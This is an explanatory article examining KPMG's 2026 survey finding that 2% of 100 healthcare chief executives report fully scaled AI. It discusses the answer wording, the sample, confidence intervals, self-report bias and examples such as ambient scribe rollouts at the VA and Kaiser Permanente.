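# KPMG's finding that 2% of healthcare organisations have scaled AI

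## What KPMG asked and what healthcare chief executives answered

In a 2026 survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, 2 of 100 healthcare chief executives said that their organisation had fully scaled artificial intelligence (AI), with measurable benefits across its core workflows. A core workflow is a sequence of tasks that an organisation cannot do without, such as diagnosing, treating, scheduling or billing. The figure comes from the 2026 Healthcare CEO Outlook, KPMG's yearly report on the healthcare chief executives in its global CEO survey. The wording of the answers comes from ICT&health's *KPMG: Only 2% of healthcare organisations have scaled AI* (2026), a 19 November article in a digital healthcare trade publication.

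The 2% is a share of the hundred chief executives who responded, although that headline presents it as a share of healthcare organisations. Each executive gave their own judgement of one organisation, and the survey did not include thousands of other hospitals and clinics.

### What healthcare organisations use AI for

"AI" in healthcare loosely refers to several kinds of software. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Image-reading programs mark a suspected tumour or fracture on a scan for a radiologist to check, or move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Risk models use records to estimate a patient's risk of, for example, sepsis or readmission within a month, so that staff can act early. Scheduling tools predict which patients will miss their appointments and help managers fill clinics and operating lists. Billing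 software proposes codes for each treatment and checks claims for errors before they go to the insurer. Chatbots answer patients' questions about appointments, test preparation or symptoms, and some draft replies for a nurse to review.

Hospitals put more effort into some of these than others. WittKieffer's *CIO Insights* (2026), an executive search firm's survey of health-system technology chiefs, lists operational efficiency and the "revenue cycle" (billing and collecting payment) among their AI priorities. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) also concentrates on scribes and billing tools. Insurers have their own uses for AI. *Healthcare Payers Don't Have an AI Problem. They Have an Infrastructure Problem* (Brewer and Goyal, 2026) discusses claims and prior authorisation, the approval an insurer must give before it pays for certain treatments. Brewer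 and Goyal, both advisers at KPMG's US firm, argue that insurers need to move from isolated AI tools to connected systems.

Chief executives had to give one answer to KPMG's question about AI, covering all of their organisation's uses of it. The head of a hospital group with an AI scribe in every consulting room but no AI in scheduling would still have had to choose a single description.

### The survey and its sample

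KPMG is a global organisation of member firms that sell audit, tax and advisory services. According to the *2025 Healthcare CEO Outlook*, the previous edition of this report, the network has 5,000 professionals who work on healthcare in more than 70 countries, including almost 200 clinicians. Their clients are governments, insurers and healthcare providers, so KPMG has a commercial interest in the survey's subject.

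KPMG surveys chief executives in many industries every year for its Global CEO Outlook, then publishes separate reports for particular sectors and regions. The 2026 survey had 1,400 respondents in 12 markets, as ICT&health reported. Of these, 100 (about 7%) were healthcare chief executives. KPMG collected the answers between 11 August and 21 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *African CEOs Put AI High on Investment Agendas*. KPMG released the cross-industry results on 15 October, about five weeks before ICT&health's article on healthcare.

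In 2025 the survey covered 11 markets: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The twelfth market in 2026 may be Africa, since that year's sample includes 176 African chief executives. The US sample has 400 respondents, according to Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026), and a German release, *Erstmals seit Jahren rechnen wieder mehr deutsche CEOs mit Wachstum* (2026), gives results for Germany. These figures describe the whole survey, and the 100 healthcare respondents may have a different geographical mix. In 2025, the healthcare respondents' organisations were most often headquartered in the US, Canada, China, India and the UK.

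The mix of respondents matters because answers about AI differ widely between regions, so the 2% is a poor guide to any one country's hospitals. EconoTimes reported that only 14% of the African chief executives said their organisation was matching or exceeding the pace of AI advances, against 66% of all respondents worldwide. If the gap is similarly wide in healthcare, a hundred respondents with a few more African hospitals among them would probably have given gloomier answers. KPMG wrote in the report on its 2025 survey that the differences between national healthcare sectors are significant, but that many of their challenges are universal.

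KPMG's 2025 list of industries had separate entries for healthcare, life sciences and insurance. If the firm kept that list in 2026, drug makers and most health insurers were counted elsewhere, and the hundred respondents mainly run organisations that provide care.

The chief executives also seem to run large organisations. Marketplace described the US respondents as chief executives of large companies, and the technology news site DigiconAsia, covering the 2025 survey, referred to chief executives of large corporations. A family practice or a small rural hospital is therefore unlikely to be among the hundred. Large organisations have more money to spend on AI, but they also have more sites and departments to cover before a rollout is complete, so it is hard to guess whether the likely absence of small providers raises or lowers the 2%.

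### The four answers

KPMG's results sort the healthcare chief executives into four groups by how far their organisation has taken AI. The table follows ICT&health's wording closely.

| State of AI in the organisation | Share of the 100 chief executives |
|---|---|
| Experimenting with AI or using it selectively, with limited impact | 41% |
| Deploying AI in multiple areas, with tangible positive results beginning to emerge | 52% |
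| AI integrated into digital and virtual care pathways | 5% |
| Fully scaled, with measurable benefits across core workflows | 2% |

A care pathway is the series of steps a patient goes through, from prevention and diagnosis to treatment, recovery and follow-up. In a digital or virtual pathway, some of those steps happen by video call, app or remote monitoring.

Since there were 100 respondents, each percentage point is one person. Fifty-nine chose an answer that describes more than experiments or limited impact. The largest group, just over half, reported AI in several areas of the organisation and some good results from it, although the phrase "beginning to emerge" leaves open how large those results are. All four answers describe some use of AI, so the 98 organisations outside the headline figure were using it too, and many reported benefits, which a reader who knew only the headline could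 easily miss.

The third answer fits poorly between the second and fourth because it describes where an organisation uses AI, while they describe how widely it uses AI and with what result. A hospital group with useful AI in many departments but little virtual care would have no reason to choose the third answer, however advanced it was. It is therefore safer to treat the 5% who chose it as organisations with a particular kind of AI use than as organisations one step short of the top.

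ICT&health also paraphrased the top answer in two ways. The article's opening describes the 2% as organisations that have fully integrated AI into their core clinical and operational processes. Further down, where it lists all four answers, the article adds the condition of measurable benefits. The second version is probably closer to the wording the chief executives saw, because two of the other three answers also combine an extent of use with a result. It is stricter, since an organisation could use AI everywhere without having measured any benefits.

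Marketplace reported that 9% of the 400 US chief executives in the same survey, who come from many industries, said current AI models had been transformational in their organisation. The gap between this figure and the 2% for healthcare does not show that healthcare lags, because "transformational" and "fully scaled" are different tests. The US answers do show that chief executives in other industries are also spending on AI well before most of them see a deep change.

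### Investment, returns and staff

KPMG asked the same hundred people about money and staff. Eighty-three per cent of them call AI a major investment priority for the next three years. Twenty-three per cent expect a return on investment within six to twelve months, and 91 per cent expect their workforce to grow over the next three years.

Two of these figures are close to those for all industries. EconoTimes reported that 79% of chief executives globally picked AI as a top investment priority and 89% expected headcount to rise. In a group of 100 people, differences of four and two percentage points are too small to show that healthcare differs from other industries.

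Healthcare chief executives seem to expect returns from AI a little sooner than respondents overall. Among all respondents worldwide, 71% expected a return in one to three years and 12% expected it to take longer. That leaves at most 17% who expected a return within a year, compared with 23% in healthcare. The healthcare figure has risen since KPMG's 2025 edition, in which 13% of healthcare chief executives expected a return within six months to a year, 70% in one to three years, 15% in three to five years and 2% later.

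The rise is odd given what Tim Walsh, who heads KPMG's US business, told Marketplace in October 2026. He said companies or investors might have expected an immediate return twelve months earlier, and had since learned that it is more complex. Walsh said companies have to revise processes that are often decades old and clean up their data before they can build AI into their work. Healthcare chief executives seem to have moved in the opposite direction. But the rise is from about 14 people out of 110 to 23 out of 100, and a somewhat different choice of respondents could produce much of it.

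The hope of a quick return is also consistent with the 2%, because the question about returns concerns money spent, while the top answer on implementation concerns the whole organisation. A hospital can recover the cost of a single billing tool within a year and still be very far from having AI in all its core workflows.

### The 2025 edition

There is no figure from the year before to compare with the 2%, because KPMG's healthcare report for the 2025 edition contains no question about how far organisations had implemented AI. That edition drew on 110 healthcare leaders within a global sample of 1,350 chief executives. KPMG collected their answers between 5 August and 10 September 2025 and published the healthcare report in February 2026.

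The survey asked several related questions, and the answers were mostly confident. Seventy-two per cent of the healthcare chief executives said their organisation was keeping pace with AI development, and 92% agreed that their board was equipped to deal with advanced technologies such as AI. Eighty-seven per cent planned to spend more than a tenth of their budget on AI over the following year.

Other answers in the survey suggest that organisations have trouble putting AI to use. When KPMG asked what pressures were driving short-term decisions, the most common answer was integrating AI into the organisation's processes and systems (35%), ahead of regulation (29%), supply chains (25%) and cybersecurity (23%). Fifty-five per cent expected the readiness of their data to be a challenge. In the foreword to the 2025 edition, Beccy Fenton, KPMG's global head of healthcare, wrote that most healthcare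 organisations were ill-prepared to make the most of AI, with fractured systems and data in bad shape.

None of this can replace an earlier measurement of full-scale use. A chief executive may believe that the organisation is keeping pace with AI while most of its tools are still in pilots, which are trials with few users or for a limited time. The 72% from 2025 and the 2% from 2026 come from different questions and could both be true of the same hospitals at the same time, so the gap between them is not evidence of a collapse. The 2% is a first reading, and KPMG would have to put the same question to a similar group of chief executives in a later year to find out whether the share is growing.

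## What counts as scaled AI

Chief executives who chose the top answer in KPMG's survey were saying that their organisation has fully implemented AI, that the AI works across its core workflows, and that the benefits are measurable. An organisation that fails any of these conditions belongs under a lower answer. "Fully implemented", "core workflows" and "measurable" have no obvious cut-offs, so two chief executives with the same software could reasonably answer differently.

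### The conditions in the top answer

Full implementation could mean that everyone who might need a tool has access to it, or that they all use it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest health system, met the first definition but not the second in primary care at its Memphis medical centre. It trained and licensed every primary care clinician there to use an ambient scribe within a month, and 55% were using it with patients. These figures come from Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country’s largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026), a sponsored article that features the scribe's maker, Abridge.

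The meaning of "fully" also depends on what an organisation thinks AI could do for it. Software can take on more hospital work each year, so a hospital that finished its planned rollout in 2024 may have many new uses to consider in 2026. A chief executive with ambitious plans may therefore report less progress than one who has the same tools but expects less from them.

ICT&health describes core workflows as both clinical and operational processes. A hospital would therefore fail this condition if it used AI in billing, scheduling and purchasing but its doctors and nurses had none, or if it used AI in diagnosis and treatment but not in administration. The word "across" suggests most or all of the core workflows but doesn't specify how many, so a chief executive whose organisation uses AI in five out of eight could decide either that it meets the condition or that it doesn't.

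The phrase "measurable benefits" is also ambiguous. It could literally mean benefits that someone could measure, even if nobody has, but it more naturally means that the organisation has figures to show. The phrase also sets no minimum size and doesn't specify whether the benefit is money, staff time, shorter waits or fewer errors.

A measurable benefit can still be small. Doctors at The Permanente Medical Group in Northern California used an AI scribe more than 2.5 million times in a year and saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation, according to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians*. That is about 23 seconds per use.

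Financial benefits are harder to measure than hours. *CFOs struggle to prove AI's value* (Condon, 2026) reported Deloitte's finding that many health systems lack mature ways to attribute financial results to their AI investments. For example, if a hospital installs AI billing software in the same year that it hires more medical coders and signs a better contract with an insurer, its income may rise, but its finance chief will struggle to say how much of the rise came from the software. A cautious chief executive in that position would avoid the top answer even if the AI were working well.

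### Why an answer with several conditions draws few takers

When an organisation has to meet several conditions at once, the share that qualifies can be much smaller than the share that meets any one of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of organisations have fully implemented their AI, 30% have it across their core workflows, and 30% have measured benefits from it. If the conditions are independent, so that meeting one makes an organisation no more or less likely to meet another, the share that meets all three and could truthfully choose the top answer is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

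The conditions are probably not independent, because an organisation with plenty of money and well-kept data is more likely to meet all of them. This correlation would raise the share of organisations that meet all three. If an organisation that met one condition had a 60% chance of meeting the next, instead of 30%, the share would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 11%. If exactly the same organisations met each condition, it would be 30%.

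There is some reason to expect a strong correlation between full implementation and measured benefits. *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), a white paper from Qventus, which sells AI software to hospitals, describes full deployment as the stage at which health systems can generate a measurable return. This definition suits a vendor that wants hospitals to buy more, but it is plausible for tools with high fixed costs.

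The 2% figure therefore does not show which condition holds organisations back. Hardly any organisations may meet one particular condition, or each of the three may be fairly common but rarely met together. KPMG would have to ask about each condition separately to find out.

Other surveys also report lower figures when the criterion is stricter. In a January 2026 release about technology executives in all industries, KPMG reported that 74% said their AI use cases were delivering business value, while only 24% achieved a return on investment across multiple use cases. The second measure is stricter because it requires a financial return, and from more than one use case.

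Becker's Hospital Review's *New CIO report*, a page promoting a survey of more than 60 health-system technology leaders, puts the share that have "scaled AI with measurable outcomes" at 4%, which is probably two or three people. The consulting firm RSM's 2026 survey of mid-sized organisations found that 40% of 70 healthcare respondents reported full AI integration across core processes. That description doesn't mention benefits, which may explain much of the gap between 40% and 4%. Organisation size probably explains some of the rest, because a mid-sized organisation has fewer departments to cover than a large hospital group and can finish sooner.

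### Adoption, pilots and wider deployment

Adoption means any use of AI. Garewal cites an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 US doctors, 81% of whom said they used AI professionally, for an average of 2.3 purposes each. A doctor who asks a chatbot to summarise a research article could count as an adopter even if their hospital has never bought any AI. Nearly all doctors could therefore use AI while very few organisations have fully scaled it.

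Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, is running a typical pilot. It is a 15-month programme with the software company Hyland and Amazon Web Services on AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks in the hospital's computer systems. The hospital will run the agents alongside its existing manual processes, starting with two administrative applications (ICT&health, *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI*, 2026). In one, the agents match suppliers' statements with invoices and look for discrepancies. Because staff will still do the work by hand, the hospital can compare the two sets of results, but it may save little or no time until the trial ends. The pilot closely matches KPMG's description of organisations that are "experimenting".

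The number of users doesn't reliably show whether a project is a pilot. About 4,000 VA staff use the department's ambient scribe, but GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* still describes the VA as piloting it. UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, tried Abridge's scribe with 250 clinicians for nine months, then began what Becker's Hospital Review described in February 2026 as a rollout across the organisation. That rollout covers nearly a third of roughly 6,000 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, or about 2,000 people, which is around half the number in the VA's pilot. A pilot ends when the organisation decides to use the tool generally, as UCHealth has done.

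Deployment in many departments goes further than a pilot but can still leave large gaps in where an organisation uses AI. Garewal also reports a survey of executives at 120 US health systems, half of whom said their organisation ran three or more AI applications. An organisation with three might have a scribe in the clinics, an image reader in radiology and a coding tool in the billing office. All three could be in permanent use with good results while AI played no part in scheduling, nursing or follow-up. Such an organisation would fit KPMG's description of AI in multiple areas but not the top answer.

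### Large deployments and hard cases

A health system could give every doctor an ambient scribe and use AI for nothing else. Doctors write notes in every consultation, so the scribe would be part of the core work of treating patients, and the system may well have measured the hours saved. It would still fall short of the top answer, because it doesn't use AI for scheduling or billing. It would qualify for the "multiple areas" answer if "areas" means departments, because the scribe is in all of them. But if the word means types of work, the system uses AI in only one, and the chief executive would have to choose "using it selectively, with limited impact", which understates the effect of a tool that every doctor has.

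Kaiser Permanente, a US non-profit that insures and treats its members, has a scribe deployment close to this imagined one. It piloted the tool for 10 weeks in early 2024, then deployed it throughout its 8 regions, 40 hospitals and 600 medical offices, according to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*. Use is voluntary, and doctors ask for the patient's approval before recording. Kaiser Permanente had 24,600 physicians and 73,600 nurses at the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente rolls out Abridge's gen AI clinical tech across 40-hospital system*, which also notes that its venture arm is an investor in Abridge, the scribe's maker. Maria Ansari, chief executive of The Permanente Medical Group, later said in an interview quoted in Abridge's *Kaiser Permanente* (2025) that the organisation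 had rolled the scribe out to 25,000 physicians.

The scribe is about as fully implemented as a voluntary tool can be, and researchers have measured a benefit in at least one region. But judged on the scribe alone, Kaiser Permanente would fit "multiple areas, with tangible positive results beginning to emerge", because the rollout was for physicians, who make up a quarter of its physicians and nurses, and the tool takes notes but doesn't manage beds or billing. Its chief executive would be answering for all of the organisation's AI, and might have grounds for a higher answer.

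The VA's scribe has spread quickly, but only a small share of staff use it. It went from a pilot at about 10 medical centres in late 2025 to a programme that aims to reach every facility during 2026. VA Providence, for example, began using it in primary care on 24 March (Charon, 2026, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence (AI) scribe assistance to roll out in Primary Care*). Abridge's manager for the VA told Becker's Hospital Review in late June that the programme was about to record its 400,000th visit. The department has over 150 inpatient hospitals and more than 400,000 employees, so 4,000 users are about 1% of its staff. Many of those employees never see patients, but the share of clinicians who use it must also be small.

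The scribe is one of many AI projects at the VA. GovCIO Media & Research counts 367 active use cases, in areas including claims processing, cybersecurity and fraud detection. "Active" overstates their progress if the count includes tools still in pilots, as the scribe was. One goal the department has yet to reach is to cut the time for processing the first claims of people leaving active duty from more than 45 days to five or fewer. The VA as a whole fits "multiple areas" well because it has many AI projects, some early results and many unfinished rollouts.

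Other large organisations have announced similar scribe projects. The US military has made a scribe available across its treatment facilities worldwide, GovCIO Media & Research reported in 2026. Northwell Health, a non-profit with 20,000 physicians and 22,000 nurses, planned in October 2025 to deploy one across 28 hospitals, according to a release from Abridge. Such announcements show that staff have access to a tool or soon will, but they are weak evidence that staff use it and weaker evidence that it brings benefits.

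A hospital might instead rely on AI for everything in a single department. Suppose its radiologists use AI to order the queue of scans, mark possible tumours and fractures, and draft reports, and the department has measured how much sooner patients get their results. Radiology would meet all the conditions for scaled AI, but the hospital would not, because surgery, nursing and billing work as before. The effects would still reach well beyond radiology, since emergency doctors, surgeons and cancer specialists all wait for scans. None of KPMG's answer options covers selective use with a large impact.

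An insurer that automates most of its claims has a better case for the top answer. Paying claims is an insurer's central task, as treating patients is a hospital's, so a single workflow covers much more of the organisation. The consulting firm McKinsey suggests that insurers may automate whole processes because their processes are standardised, while care organisations may prefer tools for particular functions. An insurer that had also automated enrolment and prior authorisation, and had measured the savings, could call itself fully scaled with little exaggeration. A hospital would need AI in a much more varied set of tasks to say the same. KPMG's hundred respondents probably include few insurers, which may make the 2% lower than a survey of the wider health sector would find.

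The last hard case is an organisation that uses AI everywhere and has never measured the effect. The VA is again a partial example. It offers staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), a report by the department's independent inspector general, found that there was "no means to measure their breadth of use" for clinical care and documentation. The inspectors had to rely on signs of interest, such as an internal AI discussion site with 10,997 active users over 90 days.

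In the sample of clinical prompts the inspectors saw, staff most often asked for help drafting notes and summarising a patient's care. The VA had no way to tag or trace the notes that AI had helped to write. Without that, it cannot compare those notes with others, so it can hardly establish whether the chatbots save time or cause mistakes. The VA's AI scribe does similar work under closer supervision. A national team checks the quality of a sample of its notes, according to Abridge's manager.

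An organisation that used AI everywhere in this unmeasured way would not qualify for the top answer under the usual reading of "measurable benefits". It would not clearly fit "multiple areas" either, because that answer includes tangible positive results. Its chief executive would probably answer from impression, and might count staff seeming pleased with the tools as a tangible result.

### Gaps and overlaps between the four answers

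These cases are hard to place because KPMG's answers combine how widely an organisation uses AI with the results and, in one answer, the type of care the AI is used for. The table shows these separately.

| Answer | How widely the organisation uses AI | Result | Kind of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenting or selective use | In trials or selected places | Limited impact | Any |
| Multiple areas | In several areas | Tangible positive results beginning to emerge | Any |
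| Digital and virtual care pathways | Not stated | Not stated | Digital and virtual |
| Fully scaled | Across core workflows | Measurable benefits | Any |

Each step up the scale combines wider use of AI with better results. A hospital that uses AI in many areas without results therefore has no accurate answer to choose, and neither does one with excellent results in radiology alone. A clearer scale would change one thing at a time, or at least have a step for each common combination.

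The answer about digital and virtual care pathways has a different problem, because it describes a kind of use rather than a degree. A hospital without virtual care that has moved well past its first positive results, but has not finished, would most likely be among the 52% who chose "multiple areas", so this group may contain organisations at very different stages. A small online clinic with one AI tool that sorts patients before video calls would appear to be ahead of Kaiser Permanente, because it could truthfully say it had integrated AI into a virtual care pathway.

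Some organisations could also fit two answers. The VA, for example, has a nationwide telehealth network, and if it built AI into that network, it would fit both "multiple areas" and "digital and virtual care pathways". Adding the 5% and the 2% to get a share of "advanced" organisations would therefore be a mistake.

### How health researchers define scaling

Health services researchers used the word "scale" long before hospitals had AI scribes, and they usually apply it to a single innovation. The World Health Organization and ExpandNet, a network of scaling-up specialists, define scaling up in *Nine steps for developing a scaling-up strategy* (2010) as a deliberate effort to increase the impact of successfully tested innovations, so that more people benefit and the change lasts in policies and programmes. Trisha Greenhalgh and Chrysanthi Papoutsi, in *Spreading and scaling up innovation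 and improvement* (2019), distinguish spread, which is copying an innovation in other places, from scale-up, which is building the infrastructure it needs to work at full scale.

By the ExpandNet definition, Kaiser Permanente has scaled up its scribe. It tested the tool in a pilot, extended it to all its regions and was still using it more than a year later. The definition does not require it to use AI for billing as well. A researcher could therefore call the scribe a case of successful scaling, and the chief executive could still correctly tell KPMG that the organisation had not fully scaled AI, because KPMG asked about everything the organisation does with AI rather than one tool.

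KPMG's wording adds breadth across workflows and benefits to the organisation. It does not require evidence from earlier tests or a lasting change. An organisation that switched on a dozen new tools in the summer of 2026 and saw good figures in the first month could have chosen the top answer in September, even if staff abandoned half of the tools by Christmas. The VA will soon have a practical test of durability, because it is due to go live on a new electronic health record from Oracle on 16 January 2027. VA leaders told Becker's Hospital Review that their first test of any scribe was whether it would connect cleanly to that system.

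The phrase "fully scaled" also doesn't distinguish spread from scale-up. Licensing an AI scribe at one more medical centre is spread. Connecting it to the health record, training new staff every month and checking the quality of its notes are parts of scale-up, and they usually take longer. In the healthcare edition of KPMG's *Global tech report 2026* (2026), which uses a different scale of AI maturity, KPMG healthcare specialist Beccy Fenton recommends that organisations "stabilize, synchronize and then scale", and writes that most digital value still comes from getting the basics right. If an organisation were following this advice by repairing its data and linking its systems before buying more AI, its chief executive would still have had to choose one of the lower answers in the survey behind the 2% figure.

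## How much two answers out of a hundred can show

Two of the hundred chief executives in KPMG's survey chose the top answer. The headline figure would have been 3% if one more had chosen it, or 1% if one of the two had decided that their benefits weren't measurable. Chance can easily produce a change that small, because a different hundred chief executives would have given slightly different answers.

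### Sampling error

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, assuming a random sample. Here, the true value is the share who would have chosen the top answer if KPMG had asked every healthcare chief executive in the group it sampled from. For 2 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7.0% by the Clopper–Pearson method and from about 0.6% to 7.0% by the Wilson method.

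The ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval are the true shares at which KPMG's result would start to be surprising. If the true share were 7%, a random sample of 100 would contain seven top answers on average, and only about one sample in 40 would contain two or fewer. If it were 0.24%, only about one sample in 40 would contain two or more. Shares outside the interval are hard to reconcile with KPMG's finding, but those well inside it are compatible with the result. With a true share of 5%, for example, about one sample in eight would contain two or fewer top answers.

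The "95%" means that if KPMG drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

News reports on opinion polls usually give a margin of "plus or minus" some number of points. That margin comes from a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share in the sample and n is the number of respondents. For 2 out of 100, the margin is 1.96 × 0.014, or about 2.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is too low.

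The formula fails because it assumes sample results spread evenly on both sides of the true share. That is nearly right for a share around 50%, but a share close to zero has far more room above it than below. The formula also estimates the spread from the sample's own share, so a sample that happens to contain few top answers gets too narrow a margin. With no top answers, the margin would be zero, even though a hundred people can't prove that no healthcare organisation has scaled AI. When the true share is 2%, the formula's 95% intervals contain it only about 87% of the time.

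| Top answers out of 100 | "Plus or minus" formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | under 0.1% to 5.4% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |

The simple formula works well enough for the two large groups in the survey. In the survey, 52% reported AI in multiple areas, but the true share could be from about 42% to 62%. Another 41% reported experiments or selective use, and that share could be from about 31% to 51%. The 11-point gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 19 points, so we can't tell from the survey which group is larger among healthcare chief executives in general.

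Sampling error will also make the next edition hard to interpret. Suppose the true share stays at 2% and KPMG surveys a new random sample of 100 in 2027. The chance of no top answers is about 13%, of one 27%, of two 27%, of three 18%, and of four or more 14%. So there is roughly a one in seven chance that scaled AI in healthcare will appear to have at least doubled when nothing has changed. KPMG would need about ten top answers out of a hundred for the rise to be statistically significant by conventional standards.

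### How KPMG finds its respondents

All these calculations assume that every chief executive in the group had the same chance of taking part. Surveys of chief executives rarely come close to this, because the people invited are busy and can decline. The methodology page of KPMG's 2025 healthcare report gives the number of respondents, their main countries, the industries and the dates. It doesn't explain how KPMG found the respondents, how many people declined or whether any respondents were clients. *Net Zero confidence rises among CEOs of US$500m+ firms* (DigiconAsia, 2025), an article on the 2025 global results, says that "No other basic methodological details were supplied."

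KPMG probably sets quotas, deciding in advance how many respondents it wants from each country or industry. KPMG's *Methodology and acknowledgments* (2022) reports 400 US chief executives in the 2022 survey, the same number as in 2025 and 2026. The round hundred in healthcare also looks like a target. Quotas ensure that no large market is missing, but the resulting mix of countries may not match where the world's healthcare organisations are.

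Healthcare is also fairly new to the survey. The 2022 industry list and the one in KPMG's *Methodology and acknowledgements* (2021) include insurance and life sciences but not healthcare, so there are few, if any, earlier healthcare samples to compare with this one.

The clearest rule is that respondents must lead organisations with annual revenue above US$500 million. KPMG (2025) applied it in its 2025 survey, and the 2021 survey had the same threshold. KPMG (2026) used it again in a smaller survey of 100 US chief executives earlier in the year, so it very probably applied to the hundred healthcare leaders too. A third of the companies in the 2025 survey, across all industries, were far above the threshold, with revenue over US$10 billion, according to KPMG's *CEO Outlook 2025* (2025).

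This threshold excludes most of the places where people receive care, including family practices, dental surgeries, single clinics, small hospitals and most care homes. Some public hospital groups are large enough to qualify, but many public services are too small, or belong to a ministry or local authority and have no chief executive of their own.

There may also be few public organisations that qualify. Emma MacLellan-Smith, who heads healthcare strategy at KPMG in the UK, wrote about the 2025 edition that putting more than 10% of the budget into AI "isn't easy for UK healthcare", where tight budgets affect investment decisions. Yet 87% of that edition's healthcare respondents planned to do so. Either the sample contained few organisations with such tight budgets, or some of their leaders were optimistic.

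Differences in willingness to take part could distort the figure even among large organisations. If chief executives who had fully scaled AI were twice as likely as others to accept KPMG's invitation, because they had a success to report, the true share behind an observed 2% would be about 1%. If they were half as likely to accept, it would be about 4%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this bias, and recruiting a thousand respondents in the same way would only narrow the interval around the same wrong figure.

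### What a chief executive can know

KPMG's figure also depends on how well chief executives know their organisations. They know what they have bought, what the board has approved and which rollouts their technology chief describes as complete. They are much less likely to know whether nurses on a night shift open the new tool, or how much of an AI-drafted note a doctor rewrites before signing it. A leader who saw only the licence figures for the VA's scribe in Memphis could honestly have called it fully implemented.

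Chief executives depend on their finance staff for evidence of benefits, and the Deloitte findings that Condon reported suggest that this evidence is often weak. Some information doesn't exist at any level, such as how widely VA staff use the department's chatbots for clinical work.

The best way to find out how far leaders and staff disagree would be to ask both groups the same questions in the same hospitals. Separate surveys give only a rough idea. Nearly all the healthcare chief executives in KPMG's 2025 survey thought their board was equipped to deal with AI. But three-quarters of clinicians lacked guidance on it, according to Pennic (2026), in *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report*, an article on research by KLAS, a firm that studies health software. These figures don't contradict each other, since a hospital can have a well-informed board and untrained staff, but they suggest that a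 leader's confidence is a poor guide to conditions on the wards. Only 13% of the chief executives in KPMG's survey named AI education, upskilling and simpler processes as their top operational priority.

The 2% comes from executives' own assessments rather than an independent technical audit, as EconoTimes pointed out about the survey's answers on keeping pace with AI. Executives have reasons to overstate progress, because they approved the spending and their boards expect results from it. They also hear about projects from managers who would rather report success.

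Overstatement matters more for a rare answer than for a common one. If no organisation in the sample had fully scaled AI, but each of the hundred chief executives had a one in fifty chance of claiming to have done so, KPMG would on average have received two such claims. Overstatement alone could therefore explain the 2%, but the same amount of it would hardly change the 52%.

Leaders can also underreport their organisation's use of AI. Staff may use chatbots on their own phones or accounts without telling anyone. Some AI is built into products that a hospital already owns, such as scanners and record systems, so a chief executive may not think of it as AI. Garewal's figure of 81% of US doctors using AI professionally probably includes some use that their employers don't know about.

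Unofficial use, however, is unlikely to have reduced the number of leaders who chose the top answer. An organisation that doesn't know about a tool hasn't implemented it and can't have measured its benefits. A leader who discovered the hidden use might change their answer from "experimenting" to "multiple areas", but would have no grounds for "fully scaled". It is more plausible that some leaders answered too cautiously. If one in ten of the 52 who chose "multiple areas" had actually met the top description, the correct count would have been about seven instead of two.

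Lichtenberg (2026), in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*, asked Tim Walsh, KPMG's US chief, how the survey could show more US chief executives planning job cuts while more were also retraining, redesigning roles and hiring for AI skills. Walsh agreed with the direction of the answers but said, "You've got to discount the percentages." He was talking about staffing, but the same caution applies to any question that asks chief executives to judge their own organisations.

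### KPMG's commercial interest

KPMG sells advice on the kind of transformation its healthcare report recommends, so if only 2% of organisations have scaled AI, the other 98% are possible customers. Beccy Fenton, its global head of healthcare, told readers of the 2026 results that the challenge is to move beyond individual applications and fundamentally redesign how care is delivered, ICT&health reported. Hospitals often hire consultants for such work. KPMG's report from the year before recommended that organisations fund change management adequately. On a closing page headed "How KPMG can help", the firm offers "market-tested digital health solutions" and asks readers to contact their local KPMG office.

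The survey also touches on other KPMG services. Cybersecurity ranked first among the risks that US chief executives listed in 2026, and Walsh told Lichtenberg that fixing old, vulnerable systems is "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for the firm.

KPMG sells help with AI, so it has little reason to make the survey's top answer easy to reach, and this could have affected the result through the wording of the answers. Looser wording would have produced a higher figure from the same hospitals. There is no evidence that KPMG chose the wording to get a low number, and a strict definition of success can be useful.

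KPMG had even more room to choose its emphasis in the commentary. In the foreword to the 2025 edition, it described healthcare organisations' data as "self admittedly" in bad shape, but the chief executives who mentioned data readiness had only called it a challenge in implementing AI, which a hospital with good data could also say.

The same edition contains another 2% figure, the share of respondents who named customer experience, which KPMG took to mean patient care, as a priority. This is weak evidence for KPMG's suggestion that chief executives may be becoming too focused on technology at the expense of people. The published shares suggest that each respondent chose a single top priority from a list. If so, many who care a lot about patients would have chosen something else, such as digitalisation, which 31% picked.

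ICT&health chose to put the 2% in its headline, but the same answers would have supported a headline about the majority who reported more than a limited impact.

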